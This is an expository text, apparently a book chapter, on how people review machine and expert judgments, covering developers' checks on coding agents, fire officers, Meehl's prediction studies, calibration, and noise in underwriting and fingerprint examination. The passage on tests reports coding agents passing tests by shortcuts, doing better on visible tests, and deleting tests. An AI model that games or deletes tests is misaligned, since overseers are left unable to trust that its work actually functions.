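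Having a football team is a useful sign that a German city is large. Cities don't acquire teams to look large, so the cue's validity doesn't depend on who uses it. But developers can train a system to produce whatever people take as a sign of quality, including the confident tone that raters tend to like. Such a cue becomes less reliable as systems get better at producing it whether or not their answers are true.

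### Shortcuts that developers use

Programmers who use AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own, have developed shortcuts for checking them. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee agents that write code. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They did most of their checking afterwards, when they had to read a large amount of code they hadn't written and reread it each time the agent revised it. Four shortcuts came up repeatedly.

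Several developers closely reviewed the agent's plan instead of its code, assuming that the agent had followed the plan. The plan was easier to review because it was much shorter and they had often helped write it. But this shortcut works only if agents keep to their plans, and one developer said that an agent sometimes follows instructions and sometimes goes "on a tangent".

Even occasional errors add up in a long plan. If an agent carries out each of ten steps correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it has only a 60% chance of getting all ten right. People tend to overestimate such chances. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which most participants chose to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) rather than on drawing one once from a bag that was half red (a 50% chance).

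One rule of thumb is to treat code as proven once it passes automatic tests, which run the code and compare the result with what it should be. One developer said that reading test results is easier than going through the code. Another thought nobody would need to look at the code if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the designer wanted. That is hard to guarantee, and relying on it moves the careful review from the code to the tests.

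A passed test is a strong cue that code works when whoever wrote it was trying to solve the problem and the test is an independent check. The cue is weaker when a coding agent also wrote the tests, or is trying to pass them rather than solve the problem. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) collects findings that language models can write tests with the wrong expected result, and that coding agents do better on tests they can see than on hidden ones, with the gap widening as programs get longer. It also cites ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so that an agent can pass only by taking a shortcut. Some agents deleted the tests.

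*Building to the Test* (2026) used 222 tests to compare agent-built software with a reference version, and concluded that agents deliver what people check rather than what they asked for. Failed tests are still informative, and the developers sensibly used them to find where the code needed attention.

Developers skimmed the agent's summary, its explanations or the names of the functions it had written. One asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data moved through the program, and found this helpful for seeing whether the main parts were there and properly connected. Skimming can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function, but it is unlikely to reveal a wrong calculation inside a function with a sensible name.

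*Trusting the agent with unfamiliar work.* Developers relied on the agent most for work they knew least about. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line, and they "looked legit", but he could judge the code only by its appearance because he had too little experience to recognise good code.

Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed. As with a majority vote, this helps only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people feel more confident when sources agree, even though overlapping sources allow less accurate predictions than independent ones. Two agents trained on much the same material may well give the same wrong answer.

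Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, much as Simon would have, because the systems produce more than anyone can read. Some developers also adjusted their effort to the stakes. One approved every line of code that was going into a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

The interviews show that developers use these shortcuts, but not how often the shortcuts fail. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and all 17 used agents regularly, though mostly for small tasks at the time. A plan or a summary leaves out more when the task is longer, so the same shortcuts may be riskier with agents that work alone for hours.

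A team can measure how reliable its own rules of thumb are. For example, it could thoroughly review a random sample of changes that passed every test and count the errors. It would have to repeat this whenever it changed the agent, because a cue that predicted correctness for one model may not do so for the next.

### Looking for confirmation

Reviewers may also look mainly for signs that an output is right. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues compared an agent's work with its explanation and concluded that it "did the right thing based on what it said". This comparison can reveal a mismatch, but if the agent misunderstood the task, its work and explanation may still agree.

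Looking only for favourable evidence can work. In Gigerenzer and Goldstein's contest, a rule that picked the larger of two cities by counting the features in each city's favour and ignoring those against it was right 65.6% of the time, almost as often as regression. It worked because large cities tend to have more of those features than small ones. Likewise, favourable evidence is worth collecting for a reviewer if a wrong output would probably lack it.

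Suppose 90% of a machine's claim summaries are correct. A reviewer confirms that the claimant's name, the date and the policy number match the file. If all three match in 99% of correct summaries and 97% of wrong ones, this raises the probability that the summary is correct only from 90% to about 90.2%. If she checks the payout instead, and it matches in 99% of correct summaries but only 30% of wrong ones, a match raises the probability to about 97% and a mismatch lowers it to about 11%.

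Experience alone may not teach a reviewer which checks are worth making. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study by Chapman and Chapman in which people without clinical training looked at cases of imaginary psychiatric patients, each with a diagnosis and a drawing of a person by the patient. Afterwards they greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients had drawn peculiar eyes, a connection that sounds plausible. They continued to see such connections even when the cases contradicted them, and they missed real ones. A reviewer who is convinced that errors come with clumsy wording could likewise grow surer of it while reading hundreds of outputs, whether or not it is true. A written count of how many clumsy and how many fluent outputs turned out to be wrong would be harder to misremember.

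## When can an expert's judgment be trusted?

Some people do learn from experience which signs to trust. In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues began to study how fire officers decide what to do when they have only seconds. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes interviews with 26 officers about 32 difficult incidents. The officers had 23 years of experience on average. They usually considered only one option, though Klein had expected them to narrow their options to two and compare those.

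### Recognition-primed decisions

The researchers identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently. Officers compared options at fewer than 12% of these points. At 127 of them, officers recognised a type of situation they had met many times and knew at once what to do. Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision.

The officer notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke and the age of the building, that match a pattern in his memory. The pattern brings one plausible action to mind. He imagines carrying it out in this building and, if he foresees no problem, gives the order. If he foresees a problem, he tries to change the plan to avoid it, and he moves on to the next most plausible action only if he can't. Like Simon's satisficer, he takes the first option that is good enough, but because he is experienced, the first one he considers is usually good.

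Patterns also create expectations, so an experienced officer can tell when something is wrong. One officer led his crew into a burning house and aimed water at what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water together did not match the pattern of an ordinary house fire.

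The study is better evidence of how experts make decisions than of how good those decisions are. The researchers did not score the decisions, relied on the officers' memories, and often had to work out for themselves what the alternatives were. Recognition also helped less in an unfamiliar fire. At an oil pumping station that burned for almost a week, officers recognised a familiar pattern at 10 of 22 decision points, compared with 117 of 134 in the other incidents, and they eventually brought in consultants.

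### Stable cues and prompt feedback

Klein admired expert intuition, while Daniel Kahneman, a founder of the heuristics-and-biases programme, distrusted it. They spent several years exploring their differences and published the result in 2009 with the subtitle "A Failure to Disagree". Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, adopt Simon's view that skilled intuition is nothing more than recognition. It therefore requires:

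- *Stable cues.* Observable features must have a dependable relationship with what happens next. Luck can still play a part, as in poker, where good bets pay off on average.
- *Practice with feedback.* People need many attempts, and they need to learn quickly and clearly whether each one was right.

A weather forecaster predicts the next day's temperature every day and can check each forecast a day later. Forecasters are less successful at predicting hail, probably in part because they get less practice at it.

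A long-range political forecaster has neither good cues nor enough chances to learn them. Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-term predictions were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that large historical developments are too complex to forecast. Tetlock's result alone does not prove this, because someone predicting a decade ahead sees only a handful of outcomes in a career and would learn little even if good cues existed. In either case, the forecaster's experience is no reason to believe the forecast.

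A reviewer of machine output may have good cues but poor feedback. Errors may leave dependable signs, such as a total that doesn't match its parts, but she may never find out which of her approvals were wrong. Suppose she approves 2,000 outputs a year, 40 of them contain errors, and she hears about only four. She appears to make one mistake in 500 approvals, but the actual rate is one in 50. If all four came to light through customers' complaints about payments, she may become good at spotting only wrong payments. The developer may also replace the machine before she has learned its typical mistakes.

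Feedback can be worse than none when the expert's own actions influence it. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which infected them and made his predictions come true. Similarly, a reviewer who looks harder at outputs she distrusts will find more errors in them, even if they are no worse than the rest.

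### Experts against simple rules

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula or table. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula or table was at least as accurate in all of them, once a calculation error in one study is corrected. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted new students' college grades after interviewing each student and reading their test results and an eight-page personal record. A formula that used only an aptitude score and school grades predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

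*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared experts with rules in predicting health and human behaviour, and found the rules about 10% more accurate on average. According to Kahneman and Klein, the rule did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and there was no real difference in 65. In most of the studies, the experts had more information than the rule. The eight studies that favoured experts had nothing obvious in common, so they don't point to a field where experts should be preferred.

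Formulas do well when every cue is weak, because statistics can detect a slight connection and a formula applies it more consistently than a person would. Lewis Goldberg showed the effect of this consistency in 1970. He built a formula to imitate each of 29 clinicians, and on new patients the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians. But Kahneman and Klein point out that these studies mostly concern outcomes that are hard for anybody to predict. The studies don't show experts overlooking strong, simple cues, and they don't justify replacing the fire officer with a formula.

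Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that the way Meehl framed the contest almost guarantees the result. In Meehl's framing, the question has a few possible answers, a machine can read the data, and predictions are scored by their average performance. Suppose 70% of past loan applicants who gave a certain set of answers repaid the loan. If the future resembles the past, nobody who sees only those answers can do better on average than by predicting that every such applicant will repay. This explains why the best possible rule wins when both sides have the same information, but not why crude formulas so often matched experts who knew more.

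Recht's argument also shows that the contest between experts and formulas does not cover open-ended questions, such as "what is wrong with this contract?" Meehl thought expertise was indispensable for these. Someone has to list the possible faults before a formula can weigh the signs of each.

A common objection to rules is that they can miss a rare fact that decides the case. In the standard example, which comes from Meehl himself, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. Grove and Meehl agree but doubt that experts meet many such cases. If experts were usually right when they overruled a formula, they would beat it overall, but in the studies they don't.

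That reasoning pools all disagreements. Suppose a clinician contradicts a rule in 200 yes-or-no cases. In 20 of them she knows of something like a broken leg, and she is right in 18. In the other 180 she has weighed the same evidence differently, and she is right in 72. Altogether she is right 90 times and the rule 110 times, so overruling it seems a mistake. Yet if she had overruled it only in the first 20 cases, she would have got 16 more cases right than the rule did. Grove and Meehl accept that something like this may happen and say they know of no study that has tested it. They recommend overruling a formula only on very clear grounds.

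Experts may also notice things that no form records, such as how a patient speaks. Often they can write down the observation as a rating and let a formula combine it with everything else. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, the psychiatric staff correctly predicted the outcome for 49% of the patients who did not improve. A scale that added up 30 ratings from patients' histories and psychiatric examinations, some of them highly subjective, did so for 85%. Reviewers of machine output could likewise rate each document on several specific points and let a formula combine the ratings, instead of giving one overall verdict. The form would still need a space for faults that nobody anticipated.

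### Skill and caution among radiologists

Experts in the same job can differ in skill, in how readily they report a problem, or in both. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, separated the two for radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays in the US veterans' health system. Patients who arrived at the same hospital at similar times were assigned to radiologists almost at random, so each radiologist there should have seen about the same share of patients with pneumonia. Yet a patient's chance of being diagnosed with it was 8.9% with a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates and 12.3% with one at the 90th.

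The researchers counted a miss when a radiologist did not diagnose pneumonia but the patient received that diagnosis within the next ten days. Radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also missed more of it. If radiologists had differed only in their criterion (c), those who diagnosed more would have missed less, so they were also worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu estimated that skill accounts for 39% of the variation in diagnoses.

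A less skilled radiologist may have good reason to diagnose pneumonia more often. If a miss is much worse than a false alarm, a radiologist who often can't tell whether a patient has pneumonia should diagnose it when in doubt. The formula given earlier for the best criterion implies the same. Suppose 10% of 1,000 patients have pneumonia and a miss is 15 times as bad as a false alarm. The table compares a radiologist whose d′ is 3 with one whose d′ is 1.5. In the last column, the hospital makes the weaker radiologist diagnose no more patients than the stronger one does.

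| | d′ = 3, best criterion | d′ = 1.5, best criterion | d′ = 1.5, same number of diagnoses as the stronger radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients diagnosed | 178 | 393 | 178 |
| Misses (of 100) | 5 | 14 | 36 |
| False alarms (of 900) | 83 | 307 | 114 |
| Total harm (15 per miss, 1 per false alarm) | 158 | 517 | 654 |

The two radiologists now look consistent, but the weaker one misses more than twice as many cases as before, and total harm rises by about a quarter. Training that raised d′ would reduce both kinds of error. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu likewise found that improving skill would do more good than imposing a uniform guideline. Their estimates depend on a model of how radiologists weigh errors, and they counted a miss only if someone later recorded the pneumonia.

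If one reviewer flags twice as many outputs as another, a manager can't tell from that difference which of them is better or whether either should change.

### Narrow expertise, confidence and seniority

An expert in one task may be a novice in another that seems closely related. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions. Auditors may be good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. A financial analyst may judge a firm's commercial prospects well but have no special ability to tell whether its shares are underpriced. An organisation that appoints a lawyer to check machine-drafted contracts should therefore ask whether she is good at finding errors in contracts, which is a different skill from writing them.

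Experts often don't notice when they go beyond what they can judge well. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After watching and interviewing each one, he felt sure he knew how they would perform. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt certain again with the next candidate, an experience he named the illusion of validity.

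Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because it rises when pieces of evidence fit together, whether or not they are independent, as with the developer whose two agents agreed. Weather forecasters and engineers seem more aware of their limits, and often decline to judge matters outside their field. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes.

Seniority is not much better as a guide. Across the 136 studies, neither experience nor professional training made much difference to how well experts performed compared with the rules. But the studies mostly concern predictions with weak cues, and experience can be valuable where cues are strong. Experienced nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them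 about particular babies found a range of cues. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. New nurses could then learn these cues from a training programme.

### Measuring calibration

People are well calibrated if they are right as often as they expect to be. For instance, of all the outputs a reviewer calls 80% likely to be correct, 80% should be correct. To measure her calibration, an organisation can ask for a probability with each verdict and group the verdicts by it. It then needs to establish which outputs were really correct, without using her own judgment to do so. Here are invented results for 500 outputs:

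| Probability she gave that the output was correct | Outputs | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 170 (85%) |
| 80% | 200 | 150 (75%) |
| 60% | 100 | 60 (60%) |

The expert is overconfident when she feels sure, but well calibrated when she has doubts. The organisation should therefore treat her "95%" as 85%. It should also keep checking the outputs she feels surest about, because they contain 30 of the 120 errors.

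Good calibration alone doesn't make a reviewer useful. Since 76% of all the outputs are correct, a person who answered "76%" every time without reading anything would be perfectly calibrated. The Brier score takes account of both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. It is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the output was correct and 0 if it wasn't. Lower scores are better. Always answering "76%" gives a score of 0.182, and the reviewer's is 0.179, so her probabilities are hardly better than a constant guess. If she had said 85%, 75% and 60% for the same groups, her score would have been 0.174. The remaining error comes from her limited ability to distinguish good outputs from bad ones, and adjusting her confidence can't reduce it.

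Small samples can give a misleading picture of a reviewer's calibration. A perfectly calibrated reviewer who is 90% confident in each of 20 judgments will be right 18 times on average, but she will be right 16 times or fewer in about 13% of such samples. Calibration also depends on the task, so good results on invoices are weak evidence of how well she judges contracts.

### Outputs the reviewer could not have produced

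A reviewer may be able to check work that she could not have done. Few people can quickly find a word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but once somebody suggests "sky", everyone can see that it fits. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a minute. Kahneman and Klein note that even grandmasters could recognise the strength of some moves by Bobby Fischer or Garry Kasparov only after somebody explained the reasoning.

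In these examples, the answer gives the reviewer what she needs to test it, but an easy test helps only if she carries it out. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. About half the students at leading American universities gave a wrong answer, as did about 90% at some less selective ones.

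Checking can also be almost as hard as doing the work. A reviewer has to read a 300-page file to be sure that a summary of it leaves out nothing important. She may have to carry out a proposed research project to judge whether it will succeed. A machine's explanation may help her follow its reasoning, but she needs enough knowledge to notice a false step. The developer mentioned earlier, who released code in a language new to him, lacked that knowledge. Reviewers who leave the work to a machine may also lose the skill they need to check it.

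Experts can usually judge professional work faster than they can do it. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI asked experienced professionals from 44 occupations to compare documents and other work products made by AI with ones made by people, without saying which were which. The tasks took a professional about seven hours on average, and assessing the results took less than two. But human graders agreed with each other only about 71% of the time, so a single expert's preference was a rather uncertain sign of quality.

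Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested whether experts' ratings of research ideas hold up once the ideas are carried out. In an earlier experiment, language-processing researchers had rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than ideas from human experts. The new study randomly assigned AI and human ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out. Other experts then reviewed the resulting papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones, and the AI's lead disappeared. The AI's ideas came from a model that is now old, so the result is weak evidence about the ideas of current systems. Human experts gave both sets of scores, but the second group could see the results of work that the first group had only read proposals for.

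## How much do people disagree with each other and with themselves?

The professionals who graded work for OpenAI's GDPval agreed with each other about 71% of the time, but that figure doesn't show why they disagreed the rest of the time. Some may be stricter than others, or they may care about different qualities. A grader might also have given the opposite answer on the same work a week later.

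### Level noise and pattern noise

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, the management professor Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out a way to separate some of these possibilities. They start with the formula given earlier for rules learned from a few cases, with noise² in place of variance:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise here is how far judgments of the same case typically scatter around their average. When several people do the same job, it has two parts:

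system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise arises because some people are stricter or more generous than their colleagues in general. Pattern noise arises because people also react differently to particular cases. Suppose three insurance adjusters value the same three claims, in thousands of dollars:

| | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
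| Ana | 22 | 29 | 36 | 29 |
| Ben | 19 | 35 | 42 | 32 |
| Cara | 25 | 32 | 48 | 35 |
| Average of the three adjusters | 22 | 32 | 42 | 32 |

The adjusters value claims 2 too high on average, so bias² is 4. Their individual averages are 3 below, equal to, and 3 above the group's average of 32, so level noise² is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6.

Because Ana is usually 3 below the group, we would expect her to give 19, 29 and 39. She actually gave 22, 29 and 36, so the differences are 3, 0 and −3. The same calculation gives −3, 3 and 0 for Ben and 0, −3 and 3 for Cara. Pattern noise² is the average of the squares of these nine differences, which is 6. System noise² is therefore 12, and the mean squared error is 4 + 12, or 16. Averaging the nine squared errors directly gives the same result.

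Ben differs from the group by $3,000 on two of the three claims. His average equals the group's, so a manager who compared only averages would see nothing unusual about him.

Ana might also value Claim 3 at 40 if she saw it again next month. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this variation *occasion noise* and count it as part of pattern noise. To measure it, the company has to give adjusters the same claims twice. If the average squared difference between an adjuster's two valuations is 4, occasion noise² is 2, because both valuations contribute to the difference. The remaining pattern noise², about 4, comes from each adjuster's lasting reactions to particular claims.

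Without the row of true values, the company could still calculate the noise but not the bias. The formula also gives equal weight to overestimates and underestimates of the same size. That may be appropriate for valuations but not for fingerprint examiners, who do far more harm by naming the wrong person than by reaching no conclusion.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein think there is typically more noise than bias, and more pattern noise than level noise (differences in overall strictness). In a passage that Econlib quotes, they trace most noise to how different judges treat particular defendants, or how different teachers treat particular students. They think occasion noise, the variation in one person's judgments from one occasion to another, is often only a small share. They call these estimates tentative and expect exceptions, such as asylum cases, where they think most of the noise is level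 noise.

### The insurance audit

Kahneman became interested in noise while advising a large insurance company. In an interview for Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*, he describes asking many of its underwriters, who set premiums, to price the same realistic cases independently. He also asked executives how far they expected two underwriters to differ, and they generally guessed about 10%. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports that the median difference was 55% for underwriters and 43% for claims adjusters. When Kahneman and his two co-authors asked 828 senior executives in various industries a similar question about expert judgments, the median guess was again 10%.

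The Jason Collins blog explains how to calculate how much people differ when they set prices. The difference for each pair of people is the gap between their two prices divided by the average of the two, and the overall figure is the average across all possible pairs. Insurance Thought Leadership gives the example of one underwriter quoting $9,500 and another $16,700. The gap is $7,200 and the average is $13,100, so the difference is 55%.

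A 55% difference between two quotes puts each about 27% from their midpoint, and nobody knows whether the midpoint is right. The figure therefore doesn't mean that a typical quote is 55% away from the right price. An overcharge doesn't cancel out an undercharge, because the company may lose money on the customer it undercharges and lose the one it overcharges to a competitor.

The audit covered one company, and the underwriters priced invented customers, so it can't show how much noise is typical. The 55% figure also combines differences in general strictness, differences over particular cases and each underwriter's own inconsistency.

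Judges have also differed widely. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* describes a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

### Fingerprint examiners seven months later

Fingerprint examiners compare a mark from a crime scene with a print from a known person. They first decide whether the mark is good enough to use. If it is, they may conclude that the two came from the same finger, that they did not, or that the comparison is inconclusive. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) reports a study for the FBI in which 72 examiners were each given 25 pairs of prints they had compared about seven months earlier. They did not know they had seen these pairs before.

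On the retest, the examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most of the changed decisions became inconclusive. For example, of the 265 identifications they had first made in a random selection of matching pairs, 20 became inconclusive and 9 became wrong exclusions. None of the 470 correct exclusions in a similar selection of non-matching pairs became an identification.

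Examiners agreed with themselves more often than with each other, and their own ratings of difficulty were a good guide to both:

| Decision | Rated difficulty | Same examiner repeated it | Another examiner agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Obvious to medium | 92% | 85% |
| Identification | Difficult or very difficult | 69% | 55% |
| Exclusion | Obvious to medium | 88% | 77% |
| Exclusion | Difficult or very difficult | 70% | 50% |

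The inconsistency was concentrated in certain pairs of prints. Examiners had originally all agreed on whether to make an identification for 257 of the 389 matching pairs in the random selection. On the retest, at least one examiner changed that decision for 2 of those 257 pairs and for 44 of the other 132.

These results don't fit the idea that occasion noise is small. If yes-or-no verdicts are scored as 1 and 0, the squared difference between two verdicts is 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree. The rate at which people disagree with themselves, divided by the rate at which they disagree with each other, therefore gives the share of system noise² that is occasion noise. On non-matching pairs, examiners disagreed with themselves about 70% as often as they disagreed with each other, so that share was roughly 70%.

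That share may be high because Ulery and colleagues deliberately chose difficult prints. When the evidence is close to an examiner's threshold, reading a mark slightly differently can change her conclusion. The seven-month gap between tests explains little of the inconsistency. When examiners judged the same mark twice within days, they agreed with themselves about whether it was good enough for an identification 92.2% of the time, compared with 89.7% after seven months.

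When examiners were retested on matches they had wrongly excluded, they repeated the error only 30% of the time. They repeated none of the four false identifications that they saw again. Most of these errors therefore did not reflect a settled view. But examiners also made new errors on the retest, and their overall rate of wrong exclusions did not change significantly.

In a later study, *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014) asked 170 examiners to mark the details they relied on, especially minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or divides. The number of matching minutiae an examiner marked was closely related to her own verdict but only weakly predicted other examiners' verdicts. In one example, of nine examiners who studied the same matching pair, six decided that the mark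 was of no value, one found the comparison inconclusive, and two made an identification.

Many countries require a minimum number of matching minutiae, often 12. Examiners can still reach different verdicts under such a rule, even though it looks objective, because they count different numbers of points. They also disagree about which parts of a print are legible. *Data on the interexaminer variation of minutia markup on latent fingerprints* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2016), a further analysis of the same experiment, reports that two examiners agreed only 65% of the time on whether a given spot was clear.

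### Rating the same idea twice

Scientists are also inconsistent when they judge research proposals. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate ideas in their own fields from 0 to 10. Each researcher rated six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a published paper, and rated the published idea again in a second round, typically about three weeks later. The researchers did not know that they would rate one idea twice.

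The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, which could easily be chance, but individual ratings changed much more. The reliability coefficient was 0.59, meaning that about 59% of the variation in ratings was stable and 41% changed between rounds. Occasion noise was about 1.6 points, so a person's rating would have to change by 4.4 points for us to be confident that their opinion had really changed. A research office that funds a proposal rated 7 over one rated 6, based on one person's scores, is relying on a difference smaller than the noise.

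People can be more consistent with themselves on simpler tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people compared pairs of responses on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again with the order reversed. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, though this is a lenient test because one point is a quarter of the scale's range. People agreed less with each other. The correlation between two people's ratings was 0.69 for the form of the responses but only 0.45 for their meaning.

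### The previous case, mood and circumstance

The previous case may be one source of occasion noise. The economists Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue studied asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires, and found that all three groups tended to decide each case the opposite way from the one before. They attributed this mainly to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar results must soon end. A reviewer who has just rejected three outputs in a row may likewise doubt that the fourth is wrong.

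Another possibility is contrast, in which an ordinary answer looks worse after an excellent one. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. The site chose which models people saw, so voters could not influence how strong the previous pair was. Seeing a stronger model in one comparison did not make people harsher in the next. This is evidence against a short-lived contrast effect on that site. It does not rule out the gambler's fallacy, because the test looked at the strength of the previous models rather than the voter's previous verdict.

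The effects of mood and circumstances on judgment are harder to study. *Noise* cites an analysis of 682 college admissions decisions in which officers gave more weight to academic strengths on cloudy days, and a finding that French judges were more lenient on a defendant's birthday. Such results call for caution because researchers can test many circumstances and report the one that seems to matter. Testing 20 irrelevant circumstances at the usual 5% threshold gives about a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have an effect. The order of cases may also depend on their merits, a problem discussed earlier with the parole-board study.

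Zhang and colleagues tested several possible influences on how researchers rated the repeated idea, including the time of day, the idea's position in the survey and the quality of the ideas just before it. None had a significant effect, though 63 people are too few to detect small effects. So far, the evidence that people contradict themselves is better than the evidence about why they do.

### Standards that change along the way

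People may also change their standards as they see more cases. Shankar and colleagues (2024) call this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine people experienced in building language-model products set up automatic checks for a model's output. The model had to pick out well-known names from 100 tweets, and the participants graded its answers as good or bad.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add new rules when they saw unexpected kinds of mistake. Five also reinterpreted existing rules. Two, for instance, at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to accept answers in which most items were proper nouns. One participant twice marked an answer as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

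Participants needed rules to grade the answers, but they had to start grading to find out which rules they wanted. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have solved this, because the participants were adapting their rules to what the model produced. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) describes people who similarly added rules about formatting and readability after seeing a model's output. The researchers were unsure how much of this was a real change of standards and how much was a reaction to those particular outputs.

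Adding a rule after discovering a serious fault is a sensible way to learn. Relaxing a rule because the machine keeps breaking it is more worrying, since the machine's failures then determine what counts as good enough. In either case, the early and late grades follow different standards, and the reviewer would have to regrade the early work. The study was too small and short to show how common either change is.

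Chen, Zheng and Zhu measured a change of standards on a much larger scale. They analysed about 1.26 million votes cast on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024, on models whose versions did not change. Voters could choose a winner, call a tie, or reject both answers as bad. For the same pair of models, the share of votes that rejected both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%.

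New voters did not cause all of the rise. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, though the log identifies voters by network address, which several people may share. People who joined later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Voters who did pick a winner in 2024 chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the beginning, so they had not become worse at telling which answer was better.

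Voters may have started to ask harder questions. Adjusting for the questions' language, subject and difficulty lowered the monthly rise only slightly, to 1.63 points, but the log did not include the questions themselves. The votes also can't show whether people raised their standards or read more closely and noticed more flaws.

The models on the site improved a great deal over the period, but voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%). The most likely explanation is that people got used to better models. This resembles the earlier finding that people widen a category as its clearest examples become rare.

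Of the 18 unchanged models that voters judged most often, 17 appeared to get significantly worse. Chen, Zheng and Zhu used votes on other unchanged models to estimate how much harsher people had become. When they subtracted that from each model's results, most of the apparent decline disappeared. An organisation that judges a machine by how many outputs its reviewers reject could therefore think the machine had got worse when its reviewers had become harsher.

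### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

Goldberg's formulas were built to copy clinicians' judgments, with no information about which judgments were right, yet they beat the clinicians. A formula can do this because it applies the clinician's own rules the same way every time.

Suppose a reviewer gives hundreds of machine-written summaries a score for how likely they are to contain an error. A statistician records a few features of each summary, such as how many of its figures differ from the source, and finds the weights that best reproduce her scores. Each of her scores is then the formula's score plus a remainder. If the remainder is only occasion noise, it has no connection with whether the summary is wrong, and

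r(reviewer) = R × r(formula)

Here r is the correlation between a set of scores and the truth, and R is the correlation between the reviewer's scores and the formula's. If R is 0.75 and r is 0.30 for the reviewer's scores, then r is 0.40 for the formula's. Removing her inconsistency is enough to produce this improvement.

The remainder may also contain knowledge that the formula lacks, like the professor's broken leg in Meehl's example. If it has a correlation of s with the truth, the equation becomes

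r(reviewer) = R × r(formula) + √(1 − R²) × s

In this example, the reviewer beats her formula only if s is above about 0.15. So her departures from her usual rules have to be right often enough to make up for the random ones.

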